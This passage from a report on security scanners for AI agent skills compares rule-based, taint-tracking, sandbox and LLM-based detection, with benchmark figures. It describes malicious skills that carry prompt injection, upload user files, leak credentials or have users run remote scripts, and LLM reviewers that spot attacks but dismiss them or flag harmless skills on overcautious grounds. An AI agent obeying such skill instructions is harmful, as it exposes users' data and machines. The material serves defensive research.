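| Skill-Veil 0.1.1 | undated | 67 rules |
| skillscan-security 0.7.0 | before July 2026 | more than 70 static rules and 15 chain rules |
| Aguara, early version | undated | 148 rules |
| Aguara 0.7.0 | 5 March 2026 | 173 rules |
| Aguara 0.10.0 | 24 March 2026 | 177 rules |
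| Inventory in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 2026 | 115,209 rules collected, 58,674 kept |

The dates for Aguara come from devops-actions' *Aguara Security Scanner* (2026), a page that republishes the scanner's release notes. Aguara's rule count may have risen from 173 to 177 only because the earlier count left out the 4 rules labeled "dynamic". The other 173 are stored as patterns.

A larger rule set doesn't necessarily cover more attacks, because developers count rules differently. Skill-Veil has separate rules for curl and wget, while SkillSpector has a single pattern for fetching and running remote scripts. Most of the rules in the table's largest set weren't written for skills.

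That inventory combines regular expressions from OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's tool for finding backdoors in open-source packages, with public collections of YARA rules. The researchers removed duplicates and rules they found unusable, which left about half. They then raised the severity of the remaining rules for patterns relevant to attacks through skills and lowered it for the others. For example, access to a standard system folder is rated LOW, opening a network connection by hand is MEDIUM, and sending out environment variables is HIGH.

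Their system treats a match only as supporting evidence that a skill is malicious, because most of the rules describe code that is suspicious in general, and many harmless skills download software or use access keys. It passes each match, with its severity and origin, to LLM agents rather than reducing the matches to a single static score. The agents weigh the match against the skill's purpose and a record of what happened when another agent tried the skill in an isolated environment.

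### What each extra rule costs

Every rule that a scanner adds can misfire on harmless skills, and the errors accumulate. As an illustration, suppose that a scanner has 100 rules, that each fires falsely on 0.5% of benign skills, and that the rules misfire independently of one another. A benign skill passes one rule with a probability of 0.995, so the share of benign skills with at least one false finding is:

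1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A scanner built from 100 rules that each misfire on 0.5% of benign skills would thus flag 39% of benign skills. With 200 such rules, it would flag 63%. To keep the scanner's false positive rate at 5%, each of the 100 rules could misfire on only about one benign skill in 2,000.

Real rules aren't independent, because a skill full of terminal commands is likely to trigger several at once. If each of 100 rules wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless skills, the combined false positive rate can range from 0.5%, if they all flag the same skills, to 50%, if no two flag the same one. A scanner can also block fewer harmless skills by blocking only on severe findings.

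*The Devil Wears Markdown* shows how badly a large general-purpose rule set can perform. In a test on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the YARA collections alone flagged 73 of the malicious skills but also 49 of the benign ones. They produced an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and only 60 per malicious skill, so the number of alerts was a very poor indicator of malice. The researchers had already set the threshold at 11 alerts to suit a separate development set, so a careless block rule doesn't explain the result.

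The most alarming results are also often harmless. The *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, a review on Rami McCarthy's website, took the five skills that each of eight scanners rated worst, 40 results in all. AI agents compared the findings with each skill's text and judged none of the 40 malicious. In 31 cases the scanner correctly detected a risky pattern, but the pattern served a legitimate purpose. In the other 9 it flagged the skill wrongly.

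Many of the 31 were security tools, whose descriptions of attacks match a scanner's rules. In SkillsMetric, legitimate security tools also dominated the highest scores among the 138,133 public skills. Length also raises a skill's rank, because McCarthy ranked skills by a sum over all their findings. One scanner reported 3,255 findings on a single skill for self-improvement.

The review shows that a hub can't find the real attacks by starting at the top of the list. It doesn't measure how often a typical finding is wrong, because it covers only the extremes and its judges were AI agents. The review also tested the scanners on three skills from a known malware campaign. The scanner agentvet detected all three, while Cisco's skill-scanner, running without its LLM stage, detected none.

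Developers define "false positive" differently. Aguara's release notes for version 0.10.0, which devops-actions republishes, claim zero false positives on benign content, but all five of Aguara's top results in McCarthy's review were harmless. Both can be true if a false positive means a wrongly matched pattern, since the review confirmed that the patterns were present, but a hub can still block an honest author's skill over a correctly matched pattern.

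Some developers therefore remove rules as well as add them. SkillSafe's *Ruleset v2026.06.05* (2026) describes a review in which AI agents checked the findings of the company's scanner. The review found a family of malicious skills and a handful of regular expressions whose false positives outweighed their usefulness. An AI reads the files behind each of the scanner's findings, so every false match uses up part of the review budget.

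### What the rules caught and missed

Yang and colleagues ran four scanners with static rules alone, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills:

| Static mode | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.05 s |
| skill-scanner | 36.1% | 12.0% | 81.8% | 4 s |
| SkillSpector | 52.0% | 17.3% | 81.9% | 1 s |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% | 70.4% | 25 s |

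The scanners that caught more attacks also blocked more harmless skills. ClawHub-Mod never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 66 malicious ones, about 61 of them in a single collection of real skills. Skillscan-security caught most attacks but blocked half of all harmless skills. Its recall is also somewhat overstated, because the rates exclude 53 skills that it failed to finish scanning, all of them malicious. Counting them as missed lowers its recall to 80.0%.

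These results don't support the claim in NVIDIA's documentation that SkillSpector's static stage has high recall. Part of the shortfall comes from the block rule. In 139 cases, the scanner reported the attack but didn't recommend against installation. Counting those along with the 461 attacks it blocked would raise its recall only to 68%.

The detection rate measured for skill-scanner depends on which findings count as a block and on the test data. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if the scanner reported a HIGH or CRITICAL finding, and its static mode caught 36.1% of attacks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert, and skill-scanner without its LLM stage caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones (55%). The two studies used different skills and possibly different scanner versions, so the block rule may not explain the whole gap.

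Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of every miss:

| Cause | ClawHub-Mod | skill-scanner | SkillSpector | skillscan-security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule captured the behaviour | 628 | 277 | 161 | 54 | 1,120 |
| Attack in ordinary language | 174 | 149 | 121 | 38 | 482 |
| Detected but graded too low | 10 | 134 | 139 | 27 | 310 |
| Wrong label in the test data | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
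| Relevant file not examined | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 820 | 566 | 425 | 124 | 1,935 |

These figures count each scanner's misses separately, so an attack that all four scanners missed counts four times. ClawHub-Mod accounts for more than half of the rule gaps. For the other three scanners combined, rule gaps make up 44% of the misses, and ordinary language and low grades make up a little over a quarter each.

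Developers can close a gap by writing another rule, but this produces more false positives. Attacks in ordinary language are harder to cover because the same request can be worded in any number of ways. The fake Bitcoin skill lost-bitcoin-10lil includes a sentence telling Windows users to download and run a program, but the sentence contains no command for a rule to match. In the OASB benchmark, whose malicious skills mostly use such language, skill-scanner's static mode caught 7.5% of attacks and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Skillscan-security, which has rules for combinations of words, caught 53.8%.

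SkillsMetric sorts attacks by type instead of by cause of failure. The researchers made 266 malicious skills, most of them by inserting an attack into a real harmless skill. At the threshold of 25 points, the method caught 62% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack type | Skills | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
| Code concealed in other data | 28 | 93% |
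| Dangerous command in plain view | 29 | 83% |
| Lasting backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Encoded attack code | 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Changing the system's settings | 9 | 22% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The method did best on attacks that leave structural traces in a file. It failed on file destruction because those attacks used the same ordinary deletion commands as legitimate clean-up scripts. The five prompt injections it caught all contained blocks of code, so the method was detecting the code rather than the instructions.

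The low rate for remote scripts is surprising, since a regular expression can easily match a command that downloads and runs one. The weights may be part of the reason, because a single such line mainly affects P, which can contribute at most 15 of the 25 points.

Many of these groups are small. None of the 11 destructive skills were detected, but the true detection rate could still be above 20%. The researchers also designed the attacks themselves, and expect a determined attacker to disguise a skill better than they did.

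### What rules see in the CSV skill

Most kinds of rules find nothing in the CSV skill. It has no scripts, so there is no syntax tree to check, and it contains no known malware for a YARA signature to match. A chain rule for secrets and network use doesn't fire either, because a spreadsheet doesn't count as a secret the way a password does, even if it lists salaries.

The outside address is the only remaining sign. SkillSpector has a MEDIUM-severity pattern for sending data to external addresses. If the upload step's wording matches it, the skill gets 10 points and the recommendation SAFE. The scanner also has a HIGH-severity pattern for instructions to send context to outsiders. If both matched, the skill would get 35 points and the recommendation CAUTION, which still doesn't block it.

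Aguara might do better if the file went to webhook.site, a public service that records whatever is sent to it, because one of Aguara's rules gives such an address a HIGH finding. Skillscan-security compares addresses with a list of known malicious ones, which SkillScan updates twice a day. A new address on an unremarkable domain would pass both checks.

### The case for rules

Despite these gaps, nearly every scanner uses rules because they are fast, cost nothing per scan, and can run on the user's own machine. Three of the four static modes needed at most 4 seconds per skill, while the fastest mode with an LLM needed more than 20. SkillsMetric scored 142 skills per second when it read only their SKILL.md files. At that rate, the 138,133 skills take about 16 minutes. Yang and colleagues estimated that scanning with an LLM costs between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill, depending on the scanner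 and the model. Running rules locally also means that nobody has to send a private skill to an outside company.

Rules are also repeatable. The same version of a rule set gives the same findings for the same files, so a developer can fix a flagged line and confirm that the finding is gone. Rules are easy to audit too, because each finding identifies the rule and the line that matched, and anyone can read an open rule to see why it fired. This helps an honest author dispute a rejection, but an attacker can read the same open rules before publishing.

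Rules are fast and cheap to run, so they are a natural first step before slower checks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a detector called SkillSieve that uses them this way. The results depend on which skills get the slower check. SkillScan recommends rejecting whatever its rules block and sending only the rest to a paid scanner. At the false positive rate Yang and colleagues measured, this would reject half of all harmless skills without further review. SkillsMetric instead proposes sending only skills that score above a threshold to an LLM for review and automatically rejecting those with the highest scores. If that threshold were 25 points, the 38% of attacks that its rules missed would never reach the LLM.

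## What does taint analysis add?

Taint analysis checks whether a secret that a skill reads can reach the network, which a chain rule does not check. It labels sensitive data as tainted and follows that label through the program.

The analyser applies the label at a source, an operation that brings in sensitive data, such as reading a password file. A sink is an operation that could do harm with the data, such as a network request. Under the propagation rules, anything a program produces by copying, joining or encoding tainted data is tainted too. A sanitiser is an operation that makes the data safe for a particular sink, such as replacing a key with asterisks before writing it to a log, so the analyser removes the label there. Encoding a key doesn't sanitise it, because the receiver can decode it. The analyser reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

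Taint analysis also works for incoming untrusted data. The source is then a download or something a user typed, and the sink is an operation that runs text as code.

### Tracing a key through five lines

This short Python script reads a service key from an environment variable and posts it to a web address:

| Line | Code | Tainted after this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `import os, http.client` | nothing |
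| 2 | `key = os.environ["CALLS_KEY"]` | `key` (source) |
| 3 | `body = "key=" + key` | `key` and `body` (propagation) |
| 4 | `server = http.client.HTTPSConnection("api.calls.example")` | `key` and `body` |
| 5 | `server.request("POST", "/login", body)` | `body` reaches the network (sink) |

If api.calls.example belongs to the company that issued the key, the script is logging in, much as clawcall does. If line 4 contained a thief's address instead, the script would be stealing the key, but the analyser would report the same flow, from the environment variable on line 2 through `body` to the request on line 5. The address isn't tainted, so it isn't part of that flow.

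SkillSpector's score doesn't separate the two cases either. The scanner rates any flow of credentials to the network as CRITICAL. Under NVIDIA's documented formula, that one finding gives a skill that contains a script a score of 65 and a DO_NOT_INSTALL recommendation, regardless of who owns the destination address.

A scanner can check the address separately. Cisco's documentation for its *Behavioral Analyzer*, the part of skill-scanner that traces data through Python, describes a HIGH finding for suspicious addresses. The example address contains the word "attacker", but a real attacker would choose a less obvious one. Cisco also added an "alignment layer" to its scanner for the servers that connect agents to outside tools. This separate step judges whether a traced path is legitimate, which the path alone doesn't show.

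### What a path shows that a keyword can't

A skill might read the user's time zone from an environment variable and, in another function, download exchange rates. Keyword rules can match both operations, and a crude chain rule can combine the two matches into a warning. Taint analysis gives no warning because it finds no path from the variable's value to the network.

Taint analysis can also reveal what an ordinary-looking operation is sending. On line 5 of the script, a keyword rule matches the upload of `body`. A scanner can establish that `body` contains a key only by tracing it back to line 2, and the result would be the same if it were named `weather`.

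SkillSpector has five taint rules:

| Flow | Severity |
|---|---|
| From a source directly to a sink, without a sanitiser | HIGH |
| From a source to a sink through other variables | MEDIUM |
| Credentials to the network | CRITICAL |
| File contents to the network | HIGH |
| Network or user input to code execution | CRITICAL |

Taint analysis still depends on rules, because someone has to list the sources and sinks. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that downloads and runs a program through Fabric, a Python library for controlling remote machines. An analyser that doesn't recognise the library's functions as sinks will find no flow, however well it traces variables.

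### Shell pipelines and flows across files

In a shell pipeline, each command passes its output to the next, so the order of the commands shows the path the data takes. If one command prints a password file, the next encodes it and the last uploads it, the taint passes from the first command to the last. According to Cisco's *Features*, skill-scanner checks pipelines this way on every scan. Its settings include a list of trusted installer domains, where an operator can supply some of the missing context for installers like SDKMAN's.

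Tracing Python takes more work because a program can branch and loop. According to the *Behavioral Analyzer* documentation, the analyser parses the code into a syntax tree, then builds a control-flow graph, which maps the orders in which the lines can run. It repeatedly carries taint labels along this graph until nothing new becomes tainted. If a script puts a key into a message in only one of two branches, a cautious analyser treats the message as tainted after the branches rejoin, because either one could run. This catches more real flows but also flags some that never happen.

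An attack may also be spread across several files. In Cisco's example, one script collects credentials, a second encodes them and a third sends them out. Cisco's *Architecture* lists "cross-file correlation" as a function of the behavioural analyser, which users have to switch on. The analyser detects this example from the combination of credential access, network use and a suspicious address in the third script. This is closer to a chain rule than to a traced path. According to the documentation, true data flow tracking between files is only partly implemented, and the tracing of shell code is lighter than that of Python and relies on heuristics.

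### Comparing access levels with a proof

Instead of following individual pieces of data, a scanner can compare a skill's declared access with its actual access, as BIV does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a scanner that adds levels of access to this comparison. It distinguishes eight kinds of resource, among them files, the network, environment variables and the shell, and four levels of access:

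NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

Each pattern in a skill sets a minimum level. A web address implies at least READ for the network, a request that posts data raises this to WRITE, and a reference to an environment variable implies READ for the environment. If the skill declares its access, SkillFortify checks the following for every resource *r*:

inferred level(*r*) ≤ declared level(*r*)

For the five-line script, it would infer READ for the environment and WRITE for the network. A skill that declares both passes this check, again regardless of who receives the key.

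Bhardwaj proves that a skill without violations can't exceed its declared access in any run, but the proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the skill's files. SkillFortify builds no control-flow graph, so the proof doesn't cover commands that a script assembles while running. It also doesn't cover anything an LLM decides to do after reading the instructions. Bhardwaj therefore doesn't claim that a skill without violations is free of malicious behaviour.

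On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the benign ones, giving it 100% precision, 92.6% recall and an F1 of 0.96. But the benchmark is easy, because its attacks and the scanner's patterns draw largely on the same incident reports, and Bhardwaj generated the benign skills to contain nothing malicious. He says skills from real installations are a harder test, because legitimate ones routinely run programs and use the network.

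Bhardwaj also reports that SkillFortify's information-flow rule caught no skills that its patterns had missed. The rule fired 44 times, always on a skill that the patterns had already caught. He leaves open whether the technique or the benchmark is responsible. The rule looks for encoding and an outside address in the same skill but doesn't trace data between them, so this result is weak evidence about taint analysis proper.

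An independent test gave much worse results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined material from 13 public collections into a benchmark of 9,740 skills. On the sources held back for testing, SkillFortify caught 25.3% of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of the benign ones. A skill it flagged was therefore less likely to be malicious than one it passed.

In the same test, Cisco's scanner with behavioural analysis flagged only 1.1% of benign skills, but it caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector's static mode caught none, although Yang and colleagues measured its recall at 52.0% on other skills, perhaps using a different version or block rule. Neither study tested Cisco's or NVIDIA's taint rules separately from their other rules.

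### When the agent carries the data

The CSV skill has no script to trace. The agent opens the user's file with its own reading tool, which adds the contents to its context, the text the model is working on. The model then writes an upload command. The whole flow happens inside the agent, so a static analyser that parses the skill's code finds neither a source nor a sink.

If the author had put the upload in a script, SkillSpector's rule for file contents could have matched. That HIGH finding alone would produce a CAUTION, not a block. Cisco's behavioural analyser also examines code blocks inside Markdown files, so it might detect an upload command in SKILL.md. It wouldn't detect a sentence that asks the agent to send the file somewhere.

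Taint is also harder to track through an LLM than through ordinary code. When a program joins a tainted string to another string, a fixed rule marks the result as tainted. An LLM that reads a file of salaries may copy the list, translate it, summarise it or ignore it, and a summary can reveal the salaries without repeating any line of the file. An analyser could treat everything the model writes after reading the file as tainted, but it would then flag a lot of harmless work.

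One solution is to turn the prose into something an analyser can trace. MalSkills, a detector by Wang, He and colleagues, uses an LLM to extract operations from a skill's text, such as a file read or an outgoing connection, and requires it to cite the lines that support each one. MalSkills then combines these with the operations in the scripts and configuration files into a graph of how data moves through the whole skill.

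In one example from the research, a skill is presented as a tool for troubleshooting remote access. SKILL.md contains an instruction to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. No single file contains the whole attack, but the graph connects the credentials to the upload.

On 200 real skills, MalSkills reached an F1 of 0.93. The researchers then ran it on 150,108 public skills, and it flagged 620 as malicious. They reviewed a random sample of 100 flagged skills and judged 76 to be malicious skills that nobody had reported before. The hubs had not yet confirmed them.

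For the CSV skill, such a graph could show a path from the spreadsheet to the outside address. The path would be a prediction of what an agent will do with the text, and it would look the same if the address belonged to a company's own validation service.

### Following marked data in a sandbox

Dynamic taint analysis runs the skill and follows the data as it moves. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) describes one such detector, SkillDetonate. It gives the skill to an ordinary coding agent in an isolated sandbox and records which files, programs and network connections the agent and the skill use.

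SkillDetonate controls every attempt to open a file in the sandbox. The skill's own files open normally. If the file is on a configured list of sensitive files, such as login keys, SkillDetonate returns a marker like #data1 instead of the real contents. Any other file outside the skill appears not to exist.

If a program reads a marked file, the detector treats every file that program writes afterwards as tainted, along with the output of any program that reads those files. It can still follow the data after encryption or compression, because it tracks which programs read and write which files instead of comparing contents. Within a single program, it tracks individual values from the read to the network request.

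Markers also solve much of the problem of tracking data through the model's context. The model has seen only #data1 in place of the sensitive value, so if it writes a command containing that marker, the value must have come from the sensitive file, however the model processed the text. Markers work better for passwords and keys, which a thief needs word for word, than for documents that are sensitive even in summary.

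SkillDetonate reports a skill that sends marked data to an address that isn't on a list of trusted destinations, writes outside approved folders, or installs a program from an untrusted source. An operator therefore still has to supply the context. SkillDetonate would report a skill that sends a key from a listed file to the service that issued it, unless that service was on the trusted list. The CSV skill would send no marked data unless the operator had listed the spreadsheet as sensitive, because the agent would otherwise be told that the file doesn't exist.

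Ji and colleagues tested the detector on synthetic attacks from a benchmark called SkillJect and on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. They used each skill in its original form and in two disguised versions:

| Test items | Number | Reported as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 450 (150 in three versions) | 96.7% |
| Benign skills from the synthetic benchmark | 150 | 2.0% |
| Real malicious skills | 622, each in three versions | 87.3% |

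When the researchers disguised the synthetic attacks with another team's method, the detector caught 89.3% of them, which lowers the average for synthetic attacks to 94.8%. They also ran the same agent and model without the detector and asked whether each skill was malicious. This caught 56.0% of the same attacks and wrongly flagged 14.0% of the benign skills, so most of the improvement came from watching what the skill did.

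To measure what taint tracking itself contributes, Ji and colleagues removed it and had the detector assess sensitive operations without tracing the data between them. Detection of synthetic attacks fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, or from 20 to 160 false alarms per 1,000 benign skills. In this test, taint tracking therefore helped mainly by keeping the detector from flagging benign skills just because they touch a sensitive file or the network, as the time-zone example suggests.

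The 2% is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms among 150 benign items. All 150 items came from the synthetic benchmark, and the researchers report no false positive rate for benign skills from a hub.

The detector's 87.6% recall on undisguised real attacks also needs some caution, because Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a Linux sandbox. If the detector missed all 81, its recall would fall to 77.5%. Many of the 703 skills are also copies, and Yang and colleagues kept only 193 after removing duplicates within and across their datasets.

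Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the undisguised real skills, more than SkillDetonate did. On the disguised versions, the Cisco scanner's detection rate fell sharply, while SkillDetonate's stayed between 83.8% and 90.5%.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* provides separate evidence that running skills as well as reading them helps catch malicious ones. Its LLM agents caught 35% of malicious skills when given the text and the results of static rules, 79% when given the text and a record of a sandbox run, and 85% when given all three.

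Running a skill is slow, however. SkillDetonate needed about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner in the same study. SkillDetonate can also observe only what the agent does. In most of the real attacks it missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Others needed an account, a key or a server that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few exceeded the 15-minute limit. A skill that passes may therefore still be dangerous if the user's agent runs on a different model and follows the instruction that the test agent ignored.

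## What does a language model add, and how does it fail?

Static rules match known wording and taint analysis traces code, so neither works well on an attack written as an ordinary sentence. An LLM can read the sentence and predict what an agent following it will do. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding an LLM greatly increased the share of attacks that scanners caught. But when an attack still got through, the scanner had usually recognised it and allowed the skill anyway.

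### How scanners use the model

Cisco's skill-scanner uses one prompt for the whole skill. It runs its rules and data-flow checks first, then joins the skill's files into a single text, leaving out whatever exceeds its size limits. It prompts the LLM for a list of findings, each with a threat category, a severity and an explanation. According to Cisco, the LLM also receives an inventory of the files and the most severe findings from the rules. The scanner then merges the two sets of findings, keeping the higher severity when a rule and the LLM report the same problem.

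SkillSpector uses three LLM analysers, which inspect each file for particular kinds of problem, such as prompt injection. According to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, they also compare a skill's stated purpose with what its code appears to do. Another LLM pass then checks every finding, including those from the static rules, against the file it came from. It keeps a finding only if it confirms the problem with a confidence of at least 0.6. SkillSpector calculates its score from the remaining findings.

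In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe their scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, which uses the model as an agent that explores the skill without running it. A program first indexes the folder and searches for suspicious signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. It passes these to the agent as clues about where to look, not as findings. The agent then repeatedly opens a file or searches for a term, reads the result and chooses its next step. This lets it follow a reference from SKILL.md to a script, and from there to a configuration file.

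The agent first collects information about the project, then audits the files by comparing the skill's stated purpose with its contents, and finally reviews its findings to remove duplicates and false positives.

Skill-vetter is also an agent, but its design is just a page of instructions. That page, *Skill Vetter* by spclaudehome, tells a coding agent to check where a skill comes from, read all its files, compare its permissions with its purpose and assign a risk level. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with web access and code execution switched off.

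The page lists 14 warning signs that call for immediate rejection, including requests for API keys. But further down, it classifies skills that handle credentials as high risk and requires a human to approve them. Each model has to resolve this contradiction itself, which may be one reason skill-vetter's results vary between models.

An LLM that reads untrusted files can also follow instructions hidden in them. AI-Infra-Guard's prompts tell the model to treat file contents as data and never follow instructions in them, and its code prevents the model from opening files outside the skill's folder. NVIDIA has also changed SkillSpector's prompt to protect against manipulation.

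### What each scanner can make of the CSV skill

Yang and colleagues use the CSV skill as an illustration and publish no scan results for it. The designs suggest that every model would read the instruction to upload the file, because SKILL.md is short.

In skill-scanner, the verdict would depend on the severity the model assigns to the upload. HIGH would block the skill, and MEDIUM would let it pass unless another finding was more severe.

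SkillSpector could detect the attack in three ways and still let it through. The two static patterns described earlier could give the skill 35 points. SkillSpector's LLM also checks for a mismatch between the skill's description and its behaviour, which has MEDIUM severity and adds 10 points. If the reviewing pass confirmed all three findings, NVIDIA's published formula would give a total of 45 points, which leads only to a CAUTION.

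A single HIGH finding is enough to reach AI-Infra-Guard's blocking threshold if it survives the review stage. Skill-vetter lists sending data to external servers as a warning sign, so an agent that followed the list literally would reject the skill. It would also reject a company's internal skill that sends spreadsheets to a validation service the company pays for.

None of the models can determine from the files who owns the address. AI-Infra-Guard can query a Tencent threat-intelligence service about suspicious addresses, which helps if other attacks have already used the same address, but not if the address is new.

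### Adding findings and discarding them

The following results come from the same 886 malicious and 591 benign skills as the static results. The rates exclude at most five failed scans per row.

| Scanner | Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | none (static) | 36.1% | 12.0% | 81.8% | 0.501 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 88.9% | 0.919 |
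| | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | 88.9% | 0.914 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 88.9% | 0.885 |
| SkillSpector | none (static) | 52.0% | 17.3% | 81.9% | 0.636 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 0.793 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 92.6% | 0.890 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 86.4% | 0.902 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 95.7% | 0.943 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 95.1% | 0.938 |
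| | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 82.2% | 0.879 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 90.6% | 0.891 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 94.3% | 0.864 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 93.8% | 0.898 |

Adding a language model raised recall most on attacks written in prose. In the OASB benchmark, adding Qwen3.6 raised skill-scanner's recall from 7.5% to 96.8%, and SkillSpector's from 11.8% to 64.5%. Using rules alone, skill-scanner caught none of the 100 attacks built from Skill-Inject, but with an LLM it caught between 81% and 85%.

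The two hybrid scanners differ in what the model may do to the rules' findings. In skill-scanner, it can add a finding or raise its severity but can't remove one. Every skill that the rules block stays blocked, so the model can't lower recall or the false positive rate. With Qwen3.6, the scanner caught 523 more attacks than the rules alone and wrongly rejected 34 more benign skills. The rules had already rejected 71 benign skills, and no model could clear them, even if it classified them correctly.

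In SkillSpector, the model can also discard findings, so it can raise or lower the false positive rate. The rate fell with Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which removed more false alarms than they added, and rose with GPT-5.4. NVIDIA's documentation gives a precision of about 87% with the LLM stage, close to the precision with GPT-5.4 and lower than with the other two models.

A model that can clear harmless skills flagged by a scanner's rules can also clear malicious ones by mistake. SkillSpector's rules alone caught 91 of the 95 malicious skills in MalWild, a dataset of real attacks that Liu and colleagues collected from public hubs. With Qwen3.6 added, the scanner caught only 46, but with GPT-5.4 it caught 94. A hub that lets a model overrule its rules therefore needs to measure how many attacks the rules catch without the model.

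Skill-scanner's add-only policy applies to the configuration used in the tests. Cisco's *FAQ* also describes an optional second LLM pass that reviews all findings and removes likely false positives, but the commands that Yang and colleagues list don't turn it on. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* claims that this pass reduces noise while preserving detection, but it would expose skill-scanner to the same risk as SkillSpector.

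### Attacks that the scanner recognised and let through

Yang and colleagues compared each missed attack with the scanner's report and logs to find out where detection had failed. They ran each scanner with three models, so the same skill can count up to three times in a column:

| Cause of the miss | skill-scanner | SkillSpector | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised but graded too low | 119 | 203 | 0 | 28 |
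| Discarded or dismissed in review | 0 | 109 | 151 | 324 |
| Attack not identified | 66 | 134 | 16 | 47 |
| Wrong label in the test data | 15 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 200 | 454 | 177 | 412 |

With the wrong labels excluded, the share of misses in which the scanner recognised the attack but failed to block it ranges from 64.3% for skill-scanner to 90.4% for skill-vetter. In the static modes, it was about 16%. SkillSpector's share of 70% may be slightly too high because its 109 discarded cases are attacks that the rules blocked and the LLM mode passed, and the rules may have blocked some of those skills for an unrelated reason.

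A hub that looks only at verdicts can miss an attack that received a low grade. NVIDIA's guide for skill authors recommends holding back a release if a scan has any critical or high finding, which is stricter than SkillSpector's DO_NOT_INSTALL threshold. A hub that followed the guide would stop more attacks but also reject more harmless skills.

The two agents left written reasons for most of their dismissals:

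| Reason for dismissing the attack | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| No executable code in the files | 92 | 90 |
| Outside the scanner's scope | 0 | 120 |
| No direct harm | 20 | 65 |
| A matter of content quality | 20 | 0 |
| Acceptable if the user fixes the problem | 19 | 0 |
| Left out without explanation | 0 | 29 |
| Legitimate behaviour | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 151 | 324 |

"No executable code" is a poor reason to clear a skill. The user's agent carries out the instructions, so an attack can work without a script in the folder. In many of these cases, the instructions told the user to run a program from elsewhere, which the scanner couldn't inspect. A scanner that applied this rule to the CSV skill would describe the upload correctly and still approve the skill.

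The "no direct harm" dismissals often overlooked harm that could come later. One skill changed the registry from which the computer would download future software packages. Skill-vetter noted that this could bring in tampered packages but let the skill pass because the change itself did no damage. In another skill, project-init, it found a command that downloaded and ran unverified code. It advised the user to remove the command or check the code, but it didn't block the skill.

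Yang, Zheng and colleagues limited AI-Infra-Guard's scope partly to reduce false alarms. They consider over-reporting the main weakness of LLM auditors, so much of each rule in their prompts describes what not to report. Their rules for auditing tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools, include a principle to report only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network.

That principle suits legitimate software with a bug but fits malicious skills badly, because the attacker has already written the instructions and has nothing left to trigger. AI-Infra-Guard made a related mistake when it dismissed a prompt injection in a skill called infrastructure-monitoring, because it treated SKILL.md as trusted text instead of something an attacker could have written. Its developers extended their approach from tool servers to skills, so the original rules may have contributed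 to such errors, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

AI-Infra-Guard also detected that a skill called financial-analysis contained instructions to bias company valuations, but dismissed them as a compliance issue, much as skill-vetter did with the biased product evaluations described earlier.

When a scanner misses an attack entirely, the causes are different. In 39 of skill-scanner's 66 such misses, the instructions in SKILL.md exceeded the size limit, so the model never received them. Sometimes the model received the attack but classified it as harmless because of its cover story. One skill for summarising YouTube videos told users to copy a script from an outside site and run it, supposedly because the skill needed an additional program. DeepSeek-V4 treated this as a normal installation step and reported no threat.

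NVIDIA prompts SkillSpector's LLM analysers not to report patterns that belong to the static rules. If an attack fits one of those patterns but is worded in a way that the rules don't match, neither the rules nor the analysers report it.

### False alarms that come from the model

Developers train commercial LLMs to avoid assisting with harmful requests, and a model may also raise false alarms by applying similar standards to the skill it is reviewing. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a skill called vibetrader because it made live financial trades without risk warnings or a request for confirmation. The missing safeguards may be a good reason to improve the skill, but they aren't evidence that its author is attacking anyone. All 90 findings that Yang and colleagues put in this category came from LLM-based modes, not static ones.

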